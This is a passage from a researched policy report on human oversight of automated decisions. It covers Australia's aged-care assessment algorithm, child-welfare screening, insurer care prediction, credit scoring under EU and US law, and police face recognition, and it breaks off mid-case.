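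The government decided before the 2024–25 budget, well before the programme started, to remove the override, according to a Senate hearing reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Assessors learned of the decision late. They had been told they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results, according to the trade publication HelloCare (2026). In a new manual released on 31 October 2025, the day before the launch, the department told them not to use the override to change a person's ongoing home-support level, for example from 3 to 4. They could still use it to recommend short-term programmes, end-of-life care or a nursing home.

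In its talking points for that day, the department described the change as a clarification that would help officials exercise their powers. But the change left officials no choice in the decision that most applicants cared about.

The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that officials later blamed some wrong results on the assessors who had entered the answers. They are partly right, since the algorithm can only use what the assessor records. But if an assessor records everything correctly and the resulting level is still plainly too low, the only way to raise it is to exaggerate the answers. That would also spoil the data the department uses to improve the algorithm.

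### Requests for review

By early June 2026, people had made 989 requests for review of decisions under the new system, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a release by opposition MP David Batt, gives the same figure for only the first five months. Even over seven months, the requests came at about ten times the monthly rate of 2024–25.

The department had finalised 606 of the requests. Aged Care Guide reports that the department affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing, which leaves 65 unexplained. Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they affirmed or changed. That share is high, but people who were satisfied with their level did not ask for a review, so it is weak evidence of how often the algorithm gets other people's levels wrong.

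### What the Ombudsman found

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigates complaints about federal agencies. In a report published on 26 October 2026, he concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life quotes him as saying that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He also doubted that the department understood the legal framework it had created.

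EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the fullest account of the findings. The law gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they considered clinically inappropriate. Public information did not properly explain how answers became levels. The department had also failed to carry out two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, which called for plain-language explanations, published rules, a way to seek review and a body to audit automated decisions. It published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was unclear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result.

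In its defence, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 completed in 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation. The department had tested the questionnaire thoroughly, but had not tested the final rules under the new law with no override. This helps to explain why critics say the department never tested the algorithm and the department says it did.

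The investigation did not check whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often it gave people the wrong level. Evidence of wrong levels comes mostly from complaints, reviews and individual cases, including more than 150 that the providers' association Ageing Australia says it has collected, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. To measure the error rate, the department could ask experienced clinicians to assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the algorithm's level, then compare their levels with the algorithm's.

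Anderson also found that the department had not verified whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications it required, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. This weakens the case for both an immediate override and the present system, because an unqualified assessor is no more reliable when correcting a level than when recording the answers.

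### Three ways to restore judgement

On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with support from the Greens, the Coalition and the independent David Pocock, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The governing Labor Party opposed the bill, and assessors still had no override power when the Ombudsman reported in October. In July, the minister promised a different kind of human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The government expects to open its review route in January 2027.

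| Proposal | Who could change a result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | A qualified assessor | The tool has understated the person's needs or priority |
| Ombudsman | The official who approves the assessment | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests |
| Government's review route | The department, after an assessor refers the case | Exceptional circumstances |

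In an interim report in November, a Senate committee made 19 recommendations, including an override at the point of assessment, and extended its inquiry to November 2027. The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's proposal. The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

A central review route would keep decisions consistent, because a small team would see every exception. It would also make people wait again. The average wait for the assessment itself was 53.5 days in October 2025, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). Anderson doubted that the route would be enough. It might work if the department answered within days and assessors could refer any case they believed was wrong, but the phrase "exceptional circumstances" suggests that far fewer cases would qualify.

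The Senate bill has a different weakness, because it would let assessors raise a level that is too low but not reduce one that is too high, although the mistakes presumably go both ways. That is easy to defend for one frail applicant, because too little care would harm the applicant more than paying for too much would harm the state. But it would steadily push up spending across the whole programme.

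### The case for a fixed result

The department's best argument for a fixed rule is that people with the same needs should get the same help. Assessors work for many organisations under contract. Left to themselves, some would be generous and others strict, and an applicant with an articulate daughter in the room might do better than one who lives alone. A fixed rule removes that variation at the final step.

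The algorithm does not remove differences in how assessors record people's answers. Two assessors may hear the same hesitant account of a fall and record different answers, which the algorithm will then turn into different levels. The department could measure the size of this problem by sending two assessors separately to the same few hundred people.

The department also says that funds are limited. Suppose assessors raised 5% of 100,000 people by one level, at an average cost of A$10,000 each a year. The extra A$50 million could otherwise pay for about 4,650 packages at the lowest level. That would be a real loss to people still in the queue, whom the assessor never meets. The argument would be stronger if the programme were spending all its money, but one MP told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. The minister blamed the underspend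 on providers' lack of capacity.

Fixed rules can also be consistently wrong. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' discretion over home-care hours with an algorithm, and Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people and in most cases reduced their hours. A nurse could see that Dobbs needed more help but had no power to give it.

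### Call screeners in Allegheny County

When somebody reports that a child in Allegheny County may be neglected, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given the screener a score from 1 to 20. The software searches county records about the family, such as earlier child-welfare reports and time in jail, and predicts how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. The screener also has the caller's account, which the software does not use. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, but a supervisor can approve an exception.

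During part of the tool's early use, a technical fault made it miscalculate some inputs, so screeners unknowingly saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

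Few other studies have observed reviewers correcting software errors during normal work. The screeners had evidence that the fault could not affect, which may explain why they did better than many participants in laboratory experiments. However, a score was "wrong" in this study only if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, so the study does not show whether screeners can recognise a correctly calculated score that is a bad guide to a particular family.

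*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines four years of decisions. If the county had used high scores alone to decide which families to investigate, the investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the tool left out.

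The county objected that nobody had proposed letting the tool decide alone. That is fair, but the comparison still shows what the screeners contributed. It does not show that their decisions were free of bias, because a 9-point gap remained, though part of any gap may reflect real differences in need.

It is hard to say whether the screeners or the tool were more accurate. The tool predicts whether the county will remove a child, which depends partly on the county's own choices, because officials rarely remove a child from a family they have never investigated. The screener, however, wants to know whether the child needs a visit now. If a screener sends an investigator to a hungry child, and the family then gets help and stays together, the screener has made a good decision, but it counts as a false alarm by the tool's measure.

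### Evidence for and against the Allegheny tool

In 2019 the county published an evaluation by Stanford University researchers, who found that after the county began using the tool, investigations identified more children who needed help and the racial gap in opening cases narrowed. But they found no evidence that screeners had become more consistent, either with each other or in their own decisions. Staff may disregard the score, so it doesn't guarantee that two similar families get the same response.

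A randomised trial in Colorado by Grimon and Mills provides stronger evidence for such tools. Only some of the teams deciding which reports to investigate could see a similar score. Children whose cases went to those teams were less likely to go to hospital with injuries later. The teams did not simply investigate the reports with the highest scores, and the researchers suggest that having the score let them concentrate on other details of the report.

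Critics object to the data used in the Allegheny score. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 paper by researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, showed that some inputs record whether a person has ever appeared in a county database, such as one for jail or mental health treatment. A parent therefore cannot lower the score by recovering or staying out of trouble. The data also come from public services, which poorer families use more, and don't include therapy that a wealthy parent pays for privately. The Associated Press reported the same year that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against parents with disabilities.

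Screeners can correct for such inputs only if they know about them. Kawakami and colleagues watched and interviewed screeners in 2022 and found that the screeners had received little information about how the tool worked and tried to guess what drove the score. Parents are in an even worse position, because an investigation can begin without the family ever learning that there was a score.

### nH Predict and the length of a stay

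In the United States, insurers also influence what care people get by deciding whether to pay for it. Many older Americans get Medicare, their public health insurance, through private companies under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth, the largest of these companies, has used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how many days of nursing or rehabilitation patients will need after leaving hospital. The tool compares each patient with a database of earlier patients.

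In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the insurer. According to their complaint, 91-year-old Gene Lokken had broken his leg and ankle, and the insurer stopped paying for his nursing home while his doctors still considered him too weak to leave. His family paid the bills for about a year, until he died. The complaint alleges that the insurer used nH Predict to override doctors, and that over 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so that reversal rate cannot be applied to refusals that were not appealed.

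UnitedHealth replies that it uses the tool to plan care and that its medical staff make the coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claims continue because of the promise in the insurance documents that clinical staff and doctors would decide. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations are true.

Other evidence suggests that staff can make the decision and still have little influence over it. The news site STAT reported that managers at the UnitedHealth subsidiary running the tool told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. An employee with that target has the authority to disagree with the software but a strong reason not to. A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that the rate at which UnitedHealth refused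 care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, although it did not show how much of the increase was due to the tool.

The federal agency that runs Medicare told these insurers in 2024 that they may use an algorithm to predict how long care will last, but must not stop paying because of the prediction alone. They must first look at the patient's current condition.

### Contractors who share the savings

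In January 2026, the same agency began its own experiment, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which is due to run for six years in six states. It applies to traditional Medicare, which had required prior approval for very few services. Technology companies now use AI to help review requests for selected treatments that the agency considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery.

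If the software suggests refusing, a licensed clinician must decide. But the contractors receive a share of the money Medicare saves by not paying for care. Suppose a contractor receives 10% and a procedure would cost $10,000. The company earns $1,000 from a refusal and nothing from an approval. If a clinician spends an hour finding a reason to approve, the company pays for that hour and loses the $1,000.

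The agency argues that some of these treatments waste a great deal of money and expose patients to needless procedures, and that a contractor paid per review would have no reason to find the waste. It also adjusts payments for the quality of reviews and lets doctors resubmit a refused request. These safeguards do little for a patient whose doctor gives up after a refusal, because the contractor then saves as much as it would by refusing useless treatment. The agency would remove that problem if it paid contractors the same for a correct approval as for a correct refusal, with outside clinicians judging a sample of decisions.

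### State laws that require a clinician

Several states have laws on who may refuse care. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other competent health professional must decide, and any AI involved must use the patient's own history, not just group data. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each of these refusals personally and use independent judgement. Texas bars automated systems from making them, wholly or partly.

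The state laws cover fewer people than their wording suggests. Federal law largely overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage, so California's act would not have protected a patient in Gene Lokken's position. Federal law also generally shields employers from state rules if they pay their workers' medical bills directly.

Requiring a clinician to decide also does not ensure that the clinician reads anything. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims picked out by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine claims. A state that wants clinicians to make real decisions could rule out reviews this fast by requiring them to record which facts in the patient's file justified each refusal.

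### What an assessor needs

Like any structured review, a care assessment needs separate ratings of factors such as mobility, memory and help from family. The record should also show which ratings led to the level the algorithm assigned. If that level looks wrong for an applicant with motor neurone disease, the assessor can then see whether an answer is mistaken or the rules leave out something relevant, such as how fast the illness progresses. The assessor should correct a mistaken answer, but a gap in the rules calls for a different level, which assessors in Australia cannot assign.

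The assessor, or the official who approves the assessment, therefore needs the power to replace the result with their own and have the change take effect immediately. Referring the case to somebody else is a weaker alternative when the person being assessed may deteriorate while waiting. The assessor or official must also remain free to use this power despite targets like the one reported at UnitedHealth and payments like WISeR's.

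Assessors who use discretion must still treat similar people alike, and the Stanford evaluation suggests that a shared score alone will not ensure this. An agency could let an assessor move a result one level in either direction and require a second qualified person for any larger change. Each change would rest on a verifiable factor that the rules omit or underrate, not on sympathy or the budget.

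The agency should then review the changes together. If forty assessors have raised the level for people with motor neurone disease for the same reason, the fault is in the rules. Rewriting the rules would give every applicant with the disease the higher level. The agency should also reopen earlier cases in which assessors followed the algorithm.

Child protection needs a variation on this, because a screener often has to act within hours, having heard only one side of the story. A supervisor could review the week's calls, compare families with similar allegations, and ask why one got a visit and another did not.

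## Deciding credit applications

An underwriter, the employee who assesses loan applications, can check the records behind a credit score but not the prediction itself. Checking the records helps only the applicants whose files an underwriter reviews.

### From application to decision

Suppose a nurse who moved to an EU country three years ago applies online for an €8,000 car loan. She enters her income, rent, job and address. The lender's software fetches her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's accounts, payments and defaults (debts that a creditor has reported as unpaid). The software then applies any "knockout rules", which reject an application because of a single fact, such as a current bankruptcy. If she passes those, it calculates her score using a scorecard, invented for this example, on which more points mean a lower risk.

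| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just pass |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 140 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 90 |
| Income left after regular payments | 130 | 120 |
| Time in current job | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 300 | 430 |

The lender approves applications that score 420 or more, sends those from 380 to 419 to an underwriter, and refuses the rest. The software therefore refuses the nurse within seconds. No employee sees that she has a thin file (very little credit history), or that its only default is a €180 phone bill she has never heard of.

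### Why underwriters see only the middle band

Most lenders reserve human review for applications near the threshold because a review is most likely to pay for itself there. Suppose this lender earns €800 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €4,200 on a default. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit is:

800 × (1 − p) − 4,200 × p = 800 − 5,000p

The lender breaks even when p is 16%, which is roughly the risk in its middle band. Suppose that a review costs €40 and splits those applicants into two equal groups with risks of 8% and 24%. The lender approves only the safer group and earns an average of €400 per loan, which is €200 per application reviewed, or €160 after paying the underwriter. Among applicants with a 60% risk, a review might separate those at 50% from those at 70%, but the lender would refuse both groups and waste the €40.

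This reasoning assumes that the records behind the score are correct. If the phone bill belongs to somebody else, the nurse may be a safe borrower whom the software has placed among the hopeless cases. A lender that reviews only the middle band can correct close calls, but it will miss a mistake this large because it has decided that checking the hopeless cases is not worth the money.

Such mistakes are not rare. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their credit reports. Correcting errors raised the scores of about 5% of them enough to put them in a lower-risk class. If the same share held among 3,000 people whom a lender refused automatically, 150 would have been refused on badly wrong records. Reading all 3,000 files at €40 each would cost €120,000, but lending to those 150 people would earn €75,000, even if all of them had only a 6% risk of default.

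A lender therefore has little commercial reason to adopt the one-way rule, under which only a person may refuse. It could still have underwriters read a random sample of automatic refusals, which would at least show how many are mistaken. A person reviews the other applications refused below the band only if the applicant asks, and applicants can ask effectively only if they know why they were refused.

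### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

An applicant who asks about a credit decision may find that nobody admits to having made it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had refused credit to a German woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

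OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which sided with SCHUFA. She appealed, and the German court asked whether calculating the score was already a solely automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts.

The Court of Justice held that a credit bureau's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly, to include the result of a calculation, and relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is low. Otherwise, the bureau would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it because lenders generally don't know how the bureau calculated it.

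A bureau in SCHUFA's position must therefore qualify for one of Article 22's exceptions before it can score people, and it must give them meaningful information about the logic it used. The bureau's objection has some force, though, because the same score may determine the outcome of one application and barely affect another, and the bureau does not see which. A bureau could find out by requiring lenders to report how they use its scores.

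The Court did not say how much weight counts as drawing strongly. A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed bureau score almost certainly draws strongly on it. A lender that sends an application to an underwriter, who then weighs payslips and bank statements, has a better case that the score was only one consideration. People refused for scoring below a fixed cutoff should therefore find it easiest to invoke the ruling. If the lender calculates its own score from bureau data, as the nurse's lender does, the lender itself makes the automated decision.

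### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the applicant must learn

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, another credit bureau, had found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary. An Austrian court found in a final decision that the bureau had not given her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. When she went to court to enforce that decision, the court asked the Court of Justice what the bureau had to do in practice.

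According to the Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a credit bureau must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. One suitable way is to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because a formula is neither concise nor intelligible to most people.

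If the bureau claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. According to the commentary, customers are still not entitled to receive the weights directly.

The nurse's lender could meet this standard without revealing its scorecard: "We used your payment history, the length of your credit history, your income and your time in your job. An unpaid phone bill of €180 lowered your score the most. Without it, an underwriter would have considered your application." She would then know which record to dispute.

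A lender can also choose a true but unhelpful variation. The nurse would probably have passed with ten more years of credit history, but she can't do anything about that. An explanation is most useful when it covers information that could be wrong or that the applicant could change.

In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for refusing to explain why its software had rejected a credit card application from a man with a high income and a good credit record. When he asked for the reason, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring.

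### The new European right to a human assessment

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a more specific right. Member states had to write it into national law by 20 November 2025 and apply it from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages, which have their own directive.

Article 18, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (2023), gives consumers rights when a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses the application, it must tell the consumer without delay, disclose that it used automated processing, and explain how to get a human assessment and contest the result.

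The new right applies when the assessment "involves" automated processing, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR requires a decision based solely on it. An applicant can therefore use the new right even if an underwriter looked at a score and then refused the application, and a lender cannot avoid the right by adding a person to the process.

Article 18 also requires the lender to verify the information it relies on, and forbids it to base the assessment only on the consumer's credit history. This helps people with little credit history, because the lender must also consider their income, expenses and assets. But the lender may grant credit only if repayment is likely, so an underwriter cannot approve the nurse's application out of sympathy.

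The article sets no deadline for the review and does not say how senior or independent the reviewer must be. In *Los derechos del consumidor*, a Spanish study of the directive, Guillem Izquierdo doubts that its safeguards will help consumers much. In a presentation on credit assessment, Muller criticised Germany's draft law for leaving the duty to explain unspecified. A lender could comply by having an employee rerun the same software and confirm the result. National regulators could prevent this by requiring the reviewer to consider evidence the software did not have.

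Consumers in countries that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Until their parliament acts, they must rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

### American refusal notices

American law entitles people who are refused a loan to the reasons, but gives them no general right to a human review. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refusal must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days, as Cohen explains in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*. A lender may not simply cite its internal policy or say that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. If one factor triggered an automatic refusal, the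 notice must name it.

The reason a lender gives for refusing credit must also be the actual one. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage because it could not tell whether the applicant's income, though high enough, would continue. "Insufficient income" would have been inaccurate, so the article suggests saying that the bank was unable to determine the income's stability.

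With a simple scorecard, a lender can find the main reasons for refusing an applicant by subtracting her points on each factor from those of applicants who only just passed. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts this comparison. The nurse is 80 points below those applicants on payment history and 50 below on length of credit history, so those are the principal reasons for refusing her.

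In a complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose a different model also gives her 300 points instead of 430, but subtracts far more for a default when the credit history is short. A default alone lowers the score by 40 points, a short history alone by 10, and the two together by 130. If the lender counts the default first, the default accounts for 40 points and the short history for 90. In the opposite order, the short history accounts for 10 and the default for 120. A common method averages the two orders, which gives 80 for the default and 50 for the short history.

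Those averages are a reasonable way to rank the reasons, but they don't measure the effect of deleting the default. If the bureau deleted it, the nurse's score would rise by 120 points, not 80. A lender that uses such a model should calculate this effect separately, because it is the figure she can act on.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's position was that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". The second circular warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from a sample form. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

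The bureau withdrew its explanation of the duty, but the duty still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the bureau issued a new circular with much the same message on 5 May 2026. That would reverse the previous year's withdrawal, so a lender should read the circular itself before citing it.

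Colorado has gone further by requiring banks, from 1 January 2027, to disclose their use of AI, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's final rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

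### Fair-lending rules after 2026

A refusal notice can reveal a wrong fact about one person, but it can't show that a model puts a whole group at a disadvantage. American regulators used to look for group disadvantage with the "effects test". Under that test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if its practice had a discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact, that it could not justify.

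In April 2026 the CFPB removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B, and the change took effect on 21 July. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. The bureau also closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact, according to Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026).

The dispute is over whether Congress authorised disparate-impact claims. The CFPB argues that the Act bans only intentional discrimination, and the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor agrees that the Act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. Fair-housing groups, who sued in Washington in May 2026, argue that the Act allows these claims and that the CFPB has no power to abolish them. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the parties will file arguments until January 2027. Two other organisations sued in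 Massachusetts in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

Even if these groups win in court, the ruling might not help people whom lenders have already refused. National Law Review's *ECOA’s Safe Harbor* points out that the Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes down the rule.

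State law is moving the other way. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that Illinois has enacted a disparate-impact standard for credit decisions. A later issue lists a lawsuit by mortgage bankers against a similar rule in New Jersey. A national lender therefore still has good reason to compare approval rates between groups.

### Lenders that judged applicants by their group

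In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its underwriting. One of its models used the average default rate at the college an applicant had attended, so an applicant with a perfect payment record could lose points because former students of the same college had defaulted. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), using this rate made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants.

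The state also alleged that Earnest used a knockout rule to refuse applicants because of their immigration status, and that it sent inaccurate refusal notices. None of the allegations went to trial. As well as paying, Earnest agreed to stop using the rule and the college default rate, adopt written policies on AI and report regularly to the state.

More human involvement would not have solved Earnest's problems, because the state's complaint was partly about its staff, who allegedly made arbitrary loan decisions. The company trained its models on those decisions. Regulators also criticised the oversight of Earnest's override processes as well as its models, according to National Law Review. If employees decide without a consistent standard, a model trained on their decisions will repeat their inconsistencies on later applications.

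In Finland, the lender Svea Ekonomi used this kind of scoring to refuse credit to a man who wanted to buy building materials online. It had no negative information about him, but its statistical score gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. In 2018 Finland's equality tribunal prohibited the method and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The lender could have judged the man on his own income and debts, but it had not looked at them.

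### Loan officers who adjust a score

Field studies of lending give mixed evidence on what people add to a score. Brown, Schaller and colleagues examined 6,669 credit assessments of small businesses at nine Swiss banks, where loan officers could adjust the rating that a common model produced. When a client's calculated rating changed, the officers reversed about one change in five. Their adjustments did little to help predict which loans would later go wrong. The officers seem to have made them partly to protect clients from changes in their interest rate, which may be good for the relationship but doesn't make the rating more accurate.

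Loan officers can still have discretion when they cannot adjust the score. Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied about 240,000 applications at a large European bank that decided on the score alone and paid its loan officers by volume. When an application fell just short, officers often re-entered the data with different figures until it passed. Loans that took more attempts defaulted more often. Many of the new figures were therefore probably not honest corrections.

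Jansen, Nguyen and Shams compared human and automated underwriting in a randomised experiment at an American car-loan company. Automated underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates. The gap was wider for riskier and more complicated loans, where lenders usually assume that experience helps most. However, Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomised trial with companies that sell to other businesses on credit, and found that the companies made better decisions when they had discretion to adjust a machine's credit model. Those companies dealt with their customers regularly and bore any losses themselves.

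These results suggest that an adjustment helps when the person making it knows something the model doesn't and has no reason to want a particular answer. A lender should therefore not let anyone who earns commission on a loan correct the data behind it. It should also require a document for each correction, and compare the default rates of adjusted and unadjusted loans. It has reason to compare approvals by group as well, because professionals in the hiring and lending experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre overrode a fair model partly to suit their own preferences.

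### Reconsidering the nurse's loan

The nurse reads the lender's explanation and asks for a human assessment. The underwriter can check most of the information used to calculate the score, as well as some information that wasn't used.

| Question | Evidence | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Is the default hers? | The phone company's contract; name, date of birth and address on the entry | The score itself |
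| Has she paid regular bills on time? | Bank statements showing rent | The judgement on her thin file |
| Can she afford the loan? | Payslips, employment contract, other debts | The amount or the decision |
| Will she keep her job? | None that settles it | Nothing beyond what the score already reflects |

The phone contract turns out to belong to a previous tenant with the same surname but a different date of birth. The underwriter removes the entry and recalculates the score. Her points for payment history rise from 60 to 150, and her total rises from 300 to 390. The underwriter has corrected an input, not overridden the score, and did not need to judge the applicant's character or prospects.

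Even if the debt had been hers, the entry might not have been valid. German law, as quoted in the SCHUFA judgment, lets a bureau count an unpaid debt in a score only in certain circumstances, such as when a court has confirmed the debt or the debtor has acknowledged it. Otherwise, the creditor must normally have sent at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and warned the debtor that a bureau might take the debt into account. The debtor must also not have disputed the debt. An underwriter can ask the creditor for the court decision, the acknowledgement, or the reminders and warning.

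At 390 points the nurse is in the middle band, where the risk of default is about 16%, and her remaining weakness is the thin file. Her bank statements show 34 rent payments, all on time. Suppose such a record was three times as common among the lender's past borrowers who repaid as among similar borrowers who defaulted. Her odds of default then fall from 16:84 to about 5:84, a probability of roughly 6%. This is well below the break-even point, so the underwriter can approve the loan and record why.

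The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). People with insecure work or informal tenancies, who are unevenly spread across ethnic groups, may lack a regular payment record. A lender can reduce this risk by counting a good rent record in an applicant's favour and ignoring a missing one.

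If the nurse could not produce her statements, the underwriter might still refuse her application. "Your application did not meet our lending criteria" and "your score was too low" would be useless to her as reasons. "Insufficient income" would be worse, because she might look for extra work when her income was never the problem. A usable reason would be "Your credit history is shorter than three years, and we could not confirm that you have paid your rent on time. If you send us bank statements for the past 12 months, we will look again."

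Whatever the lender decides, it should tell the credit bureau that the default is wrong, and tell the nurse to dispute it with the bureau too. Until the bureau deletes the entry, another lender's software could refuse her over the same phone bill.

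## Acting on face matches and risk scores in policing and courts

The nurse was nearly refused her loan because of a phone bill that belonged to somebody with the same surname. Police who use software to search for a face risk a similar mix-up, because the software matches faces by resemblance and innocent people can resemble a criminal. A wrong match can put someone in jail before anyone has heard their side.

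Courts mostly use risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. An officer can check a face match against facts such as where the suspect was that day, but a judge, like a lender, cannot check a prediction.

### How a face search produces a name

In a database search, police start with a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* explains that a trained operator compares the picture with the Police National Database, a shared library of custody photos, and the system produces a list of results. The software turns each face into a set of numbers, measures how close that set is to the one for every stored photo, and ranks the closest first.

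Face recognition software ranks the photos in a database by similarity, so if the culprit's photo is not there, the first result will be the innocent person who looks most like the culprit. Police can set a threshold so that the software returns only faces above a certain similarity, but a close enough lookalike will still pass it.

A bigger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but also a lookalike. Florida's system, FACESNXT, holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photos. If the software mistook one stranger in 10 million for the person in the picture, the database would contain about four such strangers.

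In live matching, which EU law mostly forbids police to use in public places, a camera compares each passer-by with a watchlist of people police already want to find. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* records three days at the port of Holyhead, in Wales, when the camera compared 2,038 faces with a watchlist of 1,942 people and raised no alert. At the same invented rate of one stranger in 10 million, a list of that size would cause about one false alert for every 5,000 passers-by.

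Officers can also correct an error from live facial recognition more easily than one from a database search, because the person is in front of them and can show identification. A database search may lead to an arrest warrant for somebody hundreds of miles away, who learns of the mistake only when officers arrive.

### Robert Dillon and the "93%" match

After a man allegedly tried to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, an employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance photos through facial recognition software. It returned a possible match, Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Police put his photo in a line-up, a restaurant employee picked it out, and a court issued a warrant. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. The prosecutor later dropped the charges, and his arrest record has since been erased.

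Dillon is now suing. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), a press release from the American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawyers represent him, police did not tell the court three things:

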